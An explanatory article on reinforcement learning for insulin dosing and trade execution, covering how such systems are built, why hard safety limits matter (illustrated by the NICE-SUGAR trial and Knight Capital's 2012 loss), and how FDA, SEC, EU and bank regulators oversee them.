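# Safety constraints for reinforcement learning in medicine and finance

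## What would reinforcement learning decide in a hospital or on a market?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose a sequence of actions that earns as much numerical reward as possible over time. Supervised learning, the kind of machine learning behind most diagnostic tools, might predict a patient's blood sugar an hour from now, whereas a reinforcement learning system outputs a dose. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the healthcare work, describes this as the difference between asking what will happen and asking what should be done. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024) describes a similar change in trading, where the older practice was to make a forecast and then use a separate rule to turn it into trades. Reinforcement learning merges those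 two steps.

The method suits decisions that recur, affect one another and show their results late. Clinicians already have a name for a chain of such decisions, the dynamic treatment regime, and Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, found work on it concentrated in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health. In medicine, where few of these systems have got as far as a trial on patients, the uses that matter most here are:

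- how much intravenous fluid, and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure (a vasopressor), to give in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection;
- how much insulin to give, in intensive care or at home;
- how to set a mechanical ventilator, and when to wean the patient off it.

In finance, a CFA Institute summary of a practitioners' chapter by Igor Halperin, Petter Kolm and Gordon Ritter covers four more:

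- order execution, which means splitting a large order into small ones;
- hedging, or trading to offset the risk of an option when every trade costs a fee;
- rebalancing a portfolio as prices and risks change;
- market making, or quoting prices to both buyers and sellers and earning the gap between them.

### An insulin infusion

Blood sugar often runs high after heart surgery, in patients with and without diabetes, and intensive care staff bring it down with insulin. High blood sugar is associated with infections and kidney injury, but too much insulin can push it below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the threshold for hypoglycaemia, which can disturb the heart's rhythm, damage the brain or kill. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a system that suggests an insulin dose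 for each hour of the first day.

The *state* is all the information the system has at a given hour. For GLUCOSE, this includes more than 70 features, such as recent glucose readings, laboratory values, other drugs and whether the patient is on a ventilator. The *action* is the number of units of insulin to give that hour, rounded to a whole number and never above 10. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Textbooks write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s, because some policies choose partly at random.

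The *reward* is a score that arrives after each action. GLUCOSE earns +0.2 for a reading from 140 up to 180 mg/dL and −1 for anything below 70 or from 220 upwards, with straight slopes in between. To discourage large corrections, it also loses 0.001 times the square of the dose, which is 0.1 for 10 units. The designers chose these numbers using medical judgement. A reading of 100 scores about −0.49, the same as a reading of 203, because they preferred to keep some distance from hypoglycaemia, even though the same study counts 70 to 180 as appropriate control. Another hospital could reasonably draw the curve differently, and would then get a different policy from the same data.

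The system does not chase the next reward alone. It maximises the expected *discounted return*, the sum of all later rewards with each one shrunk according to its distance:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a patient's glucose is high. A large dose would give readings of 170, 120 and 65 over the next three hours, and a moderate dose would give 200, 175 and 160. Leaving aside the deduction for dose size, GLUCOSE's reward curve scores the first sequence 0.2, −0.14 and −1, and the second −0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The large dose scores much higher in the first hour. With γ at 0.67, the value Desman and colleagues used, the moderate dose is the better choice, with a return of −0.18 against −0.34 for the large dose. With γ at 0.5, the large dose would have the higher return even though it leads to hypoglycaemia.

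So the discount factor is a clinical decision too, although it looks technical. A γ of 0.67 gives an effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), of three hours. Desman and colleagues kept the horizon short because glucose changes quickly, and a factor above 0.95 would weigh the distant future almost as heavily as the present. With a γ of 0.67, a dangerous reading six hours away counts for only 9% as much as one now. In *Insulin4RL*, a dataset of insulin infusions in intensive care, Frost and Harris (2026) ran one set of experiments with a γ of 0.999 per minute, which gives a horizon of nearly 17 hours for the same drug in much the same setting.

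A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action. It assumes the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A single glucose reading would not satisfy this assumption, because a reading of 150 means something different when glucose is falling than when it is rising. GLUCOSE's state therefore includes the previous four hours of readings, how much they changed, and how that change compared with the insulin given.

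The standard version also assumes that decisions come at regular intervals. Desman and colleagues sorted their records into hourly steps, but nurses do not measure glucose on the hour. Frost and Harris instead place a decision at every recorded glucose measurement, 376,310 of them in 12,209 patients, because that is when a clinician would most likely ask for dosing advice. The choices are to maintain the infusion, stop it or change its rate. If η minutes pass before the next decision, they discount by γ to the power η. This variant is a semi-Markov decision process.

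### A block of shares

A fund wants to sell a large block of shares by the end of the day. If it sells them all at once, its own orders will drive the price down, an effect known as *market impact*. If it waits, the price may fall for other reasons. Most exchanges use a *limit order book*, a list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. A *market order* sells immediately to the buyers offering the highest prices, and a large one uses up those offers and then sells at lower prices. A *limit order* sets a minimum price and waits in a queue, so it may sell for more but may never find a buyer.

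*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) treats selling shares as a decision problem. The public part of the state includes the best prices, the volumes waiting near them, the recent flow of orders and cancellations, and recent price drift. The private part includes the time, the number of shares still unsold, and the position of each of the seller's orders in the queue. The action divides the unsold shares among a market order, limit orders at successive prices, and a portion kept out of the market. In the paper's illustration, the algorithm starts with five lots waiting in the order book. It cancels two of those orders, sells two lots immediately, and leaves one lot waiting at each of three prices.

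The reward for each step is the cash received minus what the same shares would have fetched at the highest price buyers were offering when the sale began. The sum of these rewards over the period, divided by the size of the whole block, equals the average price obtained minus that starting price. If the starting price was 50.00 and the block sold for 49.90 a share on average, the return is −0.10 a share. Traders call a version of this measure implementation shortfall. Cheridito and Weiss do not discount later rewards because the task has a fixed end and revenue late in the period is worth as much as revenue early on.

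At the deadline, the algorithm must sell any remaining shares with a market order, at whatever price the order book offers. This rule is a modelling choice; *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which deals with buying, instead subtracts a penalty for any unfinished part of the order. Constrained decision problems offer another way to express such requirements, as limits separate from the reward. The action can also be much simpler. In *Double Deep Q-Learning for Optimal Execution* (2018), the system decides only how many shares to sell by market order in each period, and its state always includes the time and the number of shares left.

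### What the system cannot see

The Markov property might hold for a patient's true condition, but clinicians can't observe that condition directly. The record contains only noisy measurements taken at irregular times. Two patients can both have a blood glucose of 150 mg/dL while the stress of surgery is wearing off in only one of them. The same three units of insulin might leave one in range and take the other below 70. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) examines the timing of drug effects, which makes this problem worse for insulin. A dose takes effect after a delay and keeps acting, so earlier doses partly determine glucose over the next hour in a way that the current reading does not show.

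A *partially observable* Markov decision process allows for this. It keeps the hidden state and adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each, given the true state and the action. The policy then has to choose each action based on the history of readings and doses. Frost and Harris recommend a recurrent neural network or a similar model, which keeps a running summary of the history and uses it in place of the hidden state.

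On an exchange, a learning algorithm cannot see other traders' plans. The order book may show that someone is offering 5,000 shares, but not whether those are the last 5,000 or the first of half a million. Cheridito and Weiss include such a trader in their simulated market, trying to build up or sell off a position, alongside tactical traders who respond to imbalances in the book and others who submit orders at random. The algorithm observes these traders only through their effects on prices and order flow.

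The two kinds of hidden information differ in one way that matters for safety: traders can adapt to exploit someone's behavior, while a patient's liver cannot. Pippas and colleagues describe markets as systems of many agents, each with its own policy and reward. A trader who spots a regular pattern in someone's selling can change tactics to profit from it.

### Learning from trials and learning from records

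Reinforcement learning in its original form works by trial and error. Many algorithms keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return to expect from taking action a in state s. Q-learning, one of the most common, corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over all the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the reward plus the highest estimated value among those actions, and α sets how much of that gap to close. The estimates converge on the right values if the algorithm visits every combination of state and action often enough and α shrinks at a suitable rate, at least when there are few enough combinations to list in a table.

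The condition about visits is the difficult one because the system has to give an unfamiliar dose to learn what it does. Such experiments, known as exploration, are harmless in a computer game, but they run up trading costs with real shares and may harm patients. Researchers therefore often run them in a simulator, on an artificial market or virtual patients.

*Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy from a fixed set of records, without acting in the world during learning. The policy that produced those records is called the *behaviour policy*. In a hospital, it is usually a mixture of protocol, habit and judgement rather than a single rule that anyone could write down. GLUCOSE learned from admissions to a single medical centre between 2008 and 2019, so its behaviour policy is whatever mixture the staff applied over those years. On a trading desk, it would be the combined practice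 of the traders and older algorithms whose orders are in the firm's records.

Offline learning is a narrower term than *off-policy* learning, which covers any method that can use data from a policy other than the one it is improving. Q-learning is off-policy, but the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that off-policy methods often keep collecting new data as they learn. Offline learning also differs from plain imitation. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict what the clinician or trader did in each state, which makes sense if the records come from an expert. Offline reinforcement learning tries to improve on the recorded decisions, and can learn from mediocre ones as well as good ones.

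*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that an offline learner has no record of what an untaken action would have led to and cannot try it to find out. In GLUCOSE's training database, only 2.29% of the hourly doses exceeded 10 units, so an estimate for 15 units would rest on very little data. Q-learning can wrongly favor such a dose because its formula picks the action with the highest estimate, and an action with hardly any data may have a high estimate by accident. Desman and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, a variant that lowers its estimates for actions the records do not support.

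Market records also lack information about how prices would have responded to orders that nobody placed. The CFA Institute summary recommends first training the policy on a firm's records of its trades, prices and positions, then testing it in a simulator that includes market impact and delays, and only then using it in live trading, in stages.

### Who carries out the action

The same learned policy can operate under very different kinds of human oversight. Desman and colleagues want GLUCOSE to give *advice that a person may refuse*. The software would show a dose in the patient's electronic record, and a clinician would decide whether to give it. The 10-unit cap is part of this arrangement, because the designers want a physician to assess any patient who might need more. If the system suggests eight units when two would be enough, a clinician who knows the patient can still reject the dose.

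With *action under supervision*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Order execution suits this arrangement because a trader can set the quantity and the deadline and leave the individual orders to an algorithm. The CFA Institute summary lists the usual controls: caps on exposure and on the share of market volume, a way to roll back to the previous version, and a kill switch. Faster decisions leave less room for supervision. Someone has time to approve an hourly insulin dose, but decisions in high-frequency trading take microseconds to milliseconds, as Pippas and colleagues note, so people can influence a single order only through limits they set beforehand.

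Before adopting either arrangement, a hospital or a firm can run the system silently and compare its output with what people do. Desman and colleagues propose this as the first step for GLUCOSE, and the CFA Institute summary calls it shadow mode.

In a *closed loop*, the output goes straight to the pump or the exchange and the next measurement comes back without human approval at any step. The best-known medical case is the artificial pancreas for type 1 diabetes, which connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. In *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a simulation study, the policy either suspends the patient's usual background rate of insulin or multiplies it by 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* uses the last five glucose readings to set the infusion rate, up to 5.4 units an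 hour. Some designs also don't need the patient to tell the device about meals. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* reviews these designs, including a reinforcement learning controller whose developers tested it on virtual patients without telling it when they ate.

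## Why do medicine and finance demand hard limits?

Reinforcement learning maximises expected return, which is an average over many hypothetical runs of the same policy. A hospital that treats thousands of people can reasonably judge a policy by this average, but a patient goes through treatment once, and a fund has only one account. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can do well on average while almost every individual run goes badly, and names medicine and finance among the fields where the individual run is the main concern.

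### Losses that end the process

One of their examples is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% risk that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries. As a result, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onward.

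The robot chooses the safe route if it gives enough weight to later trips, but discounting reduces that weight. With a discount factor of 0.67 per trip, the factor GLUCOSE uses per hour, the direct route still has the higher return, about 265 points to 242. The safe route wins only with a factor above roughly 0.92. Death and bankruptcy, like the crowd, prevent the later gains that would have made up for an ordinary loss, and a heavily discounted return barely reflects the absence of those gains.

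A designer can attach a large penalty to such outcomes, but enough reward elsewhere can still outweigh it. On GLUCOSE's reward curve, before discounting, five hours in the best range make up for one hour of hypoglycaemia. The curve is also flat below 70 mg/dL, so a reading of 35, which is a medical emergency, receives the same penalty as a reading of 65. Raising the penalty increases the reward needed to offset it. A *hard constraint* removes this trade-off because the limit must hold at every step, however much reward the system gives up to respect it.

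### Small risks, many decisions

Suppose that each decision carries a 0.1% risk of serious harm. That sounds safe enough, but the risk over n decisions is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which comes to about 3% for 30 decisions and 39% for 500. At one insulin dose an hour, 30 decisions take little more than a day and 500 take three weeks. A trading algorithm can get through 500 before lunch. To keep the risk over 500 decisions below 1%, the risk of each one would have to be under about 1 in 50,000.

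The 39% calculation does not require the decisions to be independent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define each step's risk as the chance of catastrophe given that none has happened yet, so the chances of getting through each step multiply. The assumption that the risk is 0.1% for everyone is harder to defend. If a few fragile patients carry most of the risk, 39% overstates it for the ward as a whole and greatly understates it for them.

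Plaut and his co-authors also point out that the usual standard in learning theory is inadequate here. It requires a learner's *regret*, its shortfall against some reference policy, to shrink towards zero per step on average. A learner can meet that standard and still make any number of very serious mistakes, provided they are rare enough. When mistakes are irreparable, the total probability of making one has to be small. For the same reason, a limit on the probability of harm (a chance constraint) means little unless it is clear whether it covers one decision or the whole course of treatment.

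### A bet with a good average

Bankruptcy can result from many steps, none of them disastrous on its own. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, discusses a bet on a fair coin that adds 50% to a player's money on heads and takes away 40% on tails, for a mean return of +5% a round. If a player starts with 100 and stakes everything each time, the four equally likely results after two rounds are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, which matches a 5% gain per round, but three of the four are below 100.

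One win and one loss multiply the account by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A typical player wins about as often as they lose, so their account shrinks by 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the mean balance is about 13,000 and the median is about 0.50, from a starting balance of 100. Only one player in seven is ahead, and a few very lucky ones raise the mean.

Looking further ahead rescued the robot, but it makes this case worse, because the expected value of staking everything grows with every extra round. Baumann and colleagues report that when a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, was trained to choose how much to stake, its policies lost less than betting the whole account would, but still ended with less money than they began with.

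Capping the stake does let the typical account grow. If the player risks a fraction f of the account each round, a win and a loss together multiply it by (1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f). When f is one quarter, this product is 1.0125, so the typical account grows by about 0.6% a round. When f is above one half, the typical account shrinks. Capping the stake at one quarter lowers the mean return from 5% a round to 1.25%, but an ordinary player will see growth. A fund that limits the size of its positions makes a similar tradeoff.

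Peters used the bet in a much wider attack on economic theory. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reject that attack in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. The case for a cap doesn't depend on who is right, because a conventional economist who values the logarithm of wealth would also refuse to stake everything.

### Tight glucose control in intensive care

Real cases are more complicated than coin tosses. The next two did not involve reinforcement learning, but they concern the same kinds of decisions, insulin infusions and share orders.

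In 2001, a trial of mostly surgical patients in Leuven, Belgium, found that fewer died when intensive care staff held blood glucose at 80 to 110 mg/dL. A second trial at the same centre in 2006, on medical patients, did not find the same benefit, according to Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR*. Many professional organisations recommended tight control anyway. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports the NICE-SUGAR trial, which was designed to resolve the question. The trial randomly assigned 6,104 adults in 42 hospitals to an intensive target of 81 to 108 mg/dL or a conventional target of 180 mg/dL or less. A computerised treatment algorithm guided insulin treatment in both groups.

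| | Intensive target | Conventional target |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 115 mg/dL | 144 mg/dL |
| Average insulin per day | 50 units | 17 units |
| Severe hypoglycaemia (40 mg/dL or less) | 6.8% of patients | 0.5% of patients |
| Deaths within 90 days | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) | 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) |

The difference in deaths amounts to one extra death for every 38 patients on the intensive target. The size of this difference is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points and the staff knew which target each patient had. The rise in severe hypoglycaemia, however, is beyond serious doubt.

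The trial does not establish that hypoglycaemia killed the extra patients or that a firm floor under glucose would have saved them. The excess deaths were mainly cardiovascular, the investigators reported no long-term effects of severe hypoglycaemia, and they had not designed the study to find the mechanism. A floor would have prevented hypoglycaemia, a known harm, but perhaps only part of the damage.

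The intensive group did better on the measure that staff were trying to improve, which I find the most relevant result for a learning system.

A reinforcement learning system rewarded for near-normal glucose would have scored the trial's deadlier policy as the better one. GLUCOSE, which came after the trial, gives its highest reward to readings between 140 and 180 mg/dL, much closer to those of the conventional group.

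### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of its failure is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

In late July 2012, Knight's technicians installed new code in its order router, the program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. Power Peg originally used a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the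 function.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending a continuous stream of orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

Several limits could have contained the error, and Knight either lacked them or had not connected them to anything:

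- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders.
- The firm had no overall capital threshold that would automatically stop trading.
- The main risk monitor depended on a person watching it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when volumes were high.

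People had chances to step in. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

The loss involved no error of trading judgement, so even a learned policy with excellent judgement would have lost the money if its orders had gone through that router. Limiting the policy's choices would not have helped, because the limit would have applied before the orders reached the router. The check had to sit between the router and the exchange, and it had to work without waiting for someone to read an email.

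### Who bears the harm

About 93% of patients in the NICE-SUGAR trial were on a ventilator when they enrolled. People in that condition can seldom evaluate an insulin policy, so a relative or clinician decides for them. If the policy causes harm, the hospital may face a lawsuit and the developer may lose a customer, but the patient suffers the injury. Patients cannot diversify this risk as investors can by spreading money across several funds, and good results for later patients do not compensate one who dies.

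Traders usually choose their risks, and financial losses can be repaid. When a firm loses a bounded amount of its own capital on a bad strategy, that is an ordinary business loss. The case for a hard limit is strongest where a loss could exhaust the firm's capital or spread to others. Knight survived, with what the SEC called "significant net capital problems", and merged with another company the following year. If it had failed, clients and trading partners that it owed money could also have suffered losses.

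Some of the harm had already spread to other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% during those 45 minutes while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Others trading those shares got worse or better prices than they otherwise would have, through no decision of their own. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for Knight's failure to meet a rule on these controls.

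### Why the learner cannot simply experiment

Trial and error suits settings where errors do little harm. *Trial without Error* (2017) remarks that nobody training a system on Atari video games minds if it dies millions of times. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite situation, which it calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. Trying either one is irreversible, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result without outside information.

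They propose letting the learner ask a human mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the learner can eventually perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. One assumption is that advice for one situation carries over to similar ones. This is plausible for many clinical decisions, but two patients with similar records may respond very differently to the same dose.

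Medicine does experiment on patients, but under conditions that ordinary exploration would not meet. A central condition is *equipoise*, genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. The NICE-SUGAR trial met this condition because earlier trials conflicted and clinicians already used both approaches. Ethics committees at two universities and every participating hospital approved the study. Clinicians refused to enrol 1,094 otherwise eligible patients, and another 1,202 patients declined to take part. Some hospitals could enrol patients first and seek consent afterwards, from the patient or a legal representative. An independent committee reviewed the deaths at two planned points and could recommend stopping the trial.

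A textbook reinforcement learning algorithm may try a dose because the records contain little data on it, even when every clinician on the ward expects it to do harm. Such a test could not meet the standard of equipoise, which requires real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Choosing at random between two doses that competent clinicians already use would be much easier to defend, and would resemble an ordinary trial. Research ethics therefore restricts exploration to a narrow range of actions, with consent and oversight, and leaves the more informative extremes untested.

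In finance, the main obstacle to experimentation is cost. A trader can find out how far a large order moves the price by placing one, but gets worse prices as a result. *Adaptive Execution* (2012) treats the amount of experimentation as part of the trading problem. Its method learns about price impact while it trades, and some of this information costs nothing extra because ordinary orders move the market too. The knowledge also goes out of date as traders and trading venues change, so a firm has to keep paying to update it.

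Firms do run randomised experiments when the stakes are modest. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) analyses a year of them at AHL Partners, a London hedge fund that already used both human traders and computer algorithms to carry out its orders. In ten share-index futures markets, AHL randomly assigned orders to one or the other and compared the trading costs. An unlucky assignment made a trade somewhat more expensive, which is a much smaller risk than letting an untrained system place orders without restriction.

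Some uses of reinforcement learning in health care are low-stakes. Researchers have used it in phone apps that learn from users' behaviour when to send a motivational message or a prompt to exercise. A badly timed message is a nuisance, and the app can adjust its timing afterwards. In *SAFE_DTx*, a proposal for software that adapts treatment to each user, company researcher Rim (2026) notes that some of these apps have only simple safeguards, such as a cap on the time spent delivering the intervention. Rim's own design sets firmer limits. If a user reports suicidal thoughts, the software stops choosing exercises and alerts a clinician or carer.

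## What do regulators require of a system that learns?

In the United States, a company usually needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell an insulin-dosing system. A firm that uses an algorithm to trade shares doesn't need a regulator to approve the algorithm itself, but it must limit what the software can do and keep records. Regulators examine these limits and records afterwards, during an inspection or once something has gone wrong.

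### Advice or device

Some medical software does not need FDA review. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline. It must support the decisions of a health professional, so an app that advises patients directly does not qualify. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

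A program that looks up a dose in a hospital's insulin protocol and highlights the line it used could meet all four conditions for the exemption. GLUCOSE, which suggests hourly insulin doses after heart surgery, probably fails the last one, because a clinician can refuse its dose but can't easily check how it calculated that dose from more than 70 features. An artificial pancreas falls outside the exemption because it acts on sensor readings by itself.

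### Closed-loop devices

For closed-loop devices, the main document is FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers insulin pumps, ventilators that adjust oxygen, and systems that adjust fluids or vasopressors according to a patient's blood pressure. The recommendations are not binding, but a separate regulation requires manufacturers to verify a design (show that it meets its specifications) and validate it (show that it meets users' needs). FDA reviews the results before the device goes on sale.

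Most of the recommended safeguards would make sense whether a neural network or a simple formula chose the dose. The FDA suggests limits on the smallest and largest dose, on how quickly the dose can change, and on the total over time, including any amount the body has not yet responded to. The limit on the total matters for a home insulin pump because insulin delivered under the skin acts for several hours, so several doses that are each within the maximum can together cause hypoglycaemia.

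The manufacturer also has to plan for failure. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the device might switch to a fallback mode, in which it continues at a preset rate and alerts the user. FDA recommends testing whether users can take over in the time available. It also recommends logging mode changes, settings and clinicians' interventions so that investigators can find the cause of an accident.

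Automation can hide a problem. For example, a device might keep raising a vasopressor dose to hold blood pressure steady while the patient bleeds internally. Because the pressure stays normal, its alarm doesn't sound, and staff may not notice that the patient needs more and more of the drug. The FDA therefore recommends displaying past and present doses, with alarms where necessary.

For much of the engineering detail, FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop controllers, or to an equivalent method. Under the standard, a manufacturer specifies how the controlled variable should behave, including how quickly it should settle and how far it may overshoot its target. The manufacturer identifies disturbances, such as a meal or a second drug, and shows how the controller responds to them. FDA wants tests under normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions,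 across the range of patients and settings.

FDA's guidance covers machine learning only briefly. The agency recommends that manufacturers describe the model, how they trained it, and how the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. It left out more specific recommendations and asks manufacturers to discuss their test plans with it in advance.

Automated insulin dosing controllers that can work with different makers' sensors and pumps must also meet binding rules called *special controls* (21 CFR 862.1356). The manufacturer must supply clinical data that represent the intended users, and a study showing that those users can operate the device safely. It must also show that treatment stays safe when the sensor, controller and pump lose contact with one another. FDA can require further data collection after sale to look for rare harms. A learned controller would have to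 meet the same requirements as a conventional one.

### Limits on orders

SEC Rule 15c3-5, which Knight Capital broke, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that give their customers that access. The closest European equivalent, a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm.

| | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before an order leaves | Preset credit or capital thresholds; limits on price and size; a check for duplicate orders | Price bands; maximum order value and volume; limits on the number of messages and on repeated automatic trades |
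| Testing the algorithm | No specific requirement | Before first use and before any substantial update, away from live trading |
| Stopping | Rejection of orders that breach a limit | A kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders |
| Regular review | At least yearly, with certification by the chief executive | A yearly self-assessment, including a stress test at twice the busiest level of the past six months |

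Neither rule sets numerical limits. A broker chooses its own capital threshold, and the SEC can later argue that the choice was unreasonable. But the American rule requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, with narrow exceptions, so a hedge fund whose algorithm trades through the broker cannot loosen them.

Under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise each new or substantially updated algorithm. The firm then introduces it with limits on the number of instruments, orders and trading venues and on the size of its positions. Staff monitor trading in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so a five-second alert would have come after about 7,000 trades.

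### Model risk at banks

For fifteen years, American banks followed a supervisory letter called SR 11-7 when testing the models behind their decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators issued the same text, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The bank's own validators examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as markets and customers change. They should have enough expertise and independence to criticise the model, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model sooner if it explains the model's limitations to those concerned and adds controls, such as a cap on its use.

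Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew the agency's examination handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

It is unclear whether the guidance covers a reinforcement learning policy. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", and excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. An execution policy may contain estimates of future returns, but its output is an order. A bank could argue that the policy is agentic because it acts by itself, or that it is an ordinary statistical model with a trading rule attached. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned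 to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems according to their use. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs such an assessment, so a dosing adviser and an artificial pancreas would normally count as high-risk. Software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals is also high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Algorithmic trading is not on the high-risk list.

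As a result, a program that scores one person's loan application faces stricter AI rules than one that trades billions of euros of shares. The Act's categories are based on harm to people's health, safety and rights, while RTS 6 deals with disorderly trading. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, use suitable data, keep automatic logs, arrange human oversight, and test for accuracy and robustness. Credit scoring providers mostly assess their own compliance.

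None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for credit scoring and August 2027 for devices, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Europe's existing device and trading rules supply most of the requirements.

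### Tests instead of proofs

None of these rules requires a developer to prove anything mathematically about a learned policy. The closest requirement is to show that a closed-loop device meets its specifications in foreseeable worst cases, which a manufacturer can do with experiments, simulations and clinical data. FDA notes that basing a controller on a mathematical model of the body can make the controller easier to evaluate, but it accepts other designs. The Federal Reserve accepts that comparing a model with others, or measuring how interpretable it is, may be more practical than examining its theory.

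Limits outside the policy are much easier to check. If the last line of the software replaces any dose above 10 units with 10, a reviewer can see that the cap holds for every policy without understanding the neural network, provided that the pump delivers the dose the software sets. But a dose under the cap can still be too large for a particular patient, and only evidence about the policy itself could show how often that happens.

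### Approved versions and continued learning

Test results for a policy apply only to the version that was tested. Suppose a hospital tests a dosing system on 2,000 patients, and the manufacturer then retrains it on another year of records. The new version might give the same dose as the old one in 98% of cases, with most of the differences in patients with failing kidneys. The old trial would provide little evidence about the safety of the changed doses.

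American device law requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A system that retrained itself every night could need hundreds of submissions a year, so developers have in practice frozen the policy. But a frozen policy can become less safe over time. Hospitals adopt new drugs and protocols and admit different patients, so the situations in which it is used drift away from those in its training data (distribution shift).

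Congress created a way around repeated submissions in December 2022, and FDA explained it in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. A manufacturer can ask FDA to authorise future changes along with the device. The plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for making and testing the change, including the results that the new version must achieve;
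- an assessment of benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

A plan for a system like GLUCOSE might allow yearly retraining on records from new hospitals, as long as the inputs and the 10-unit cap stay the same. The manufacturer would release the new version only if it passed preset tests on data withheld from training. FDA says that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. Raising the cap to 20 units would fall outside the plan and would probably need a new submission.

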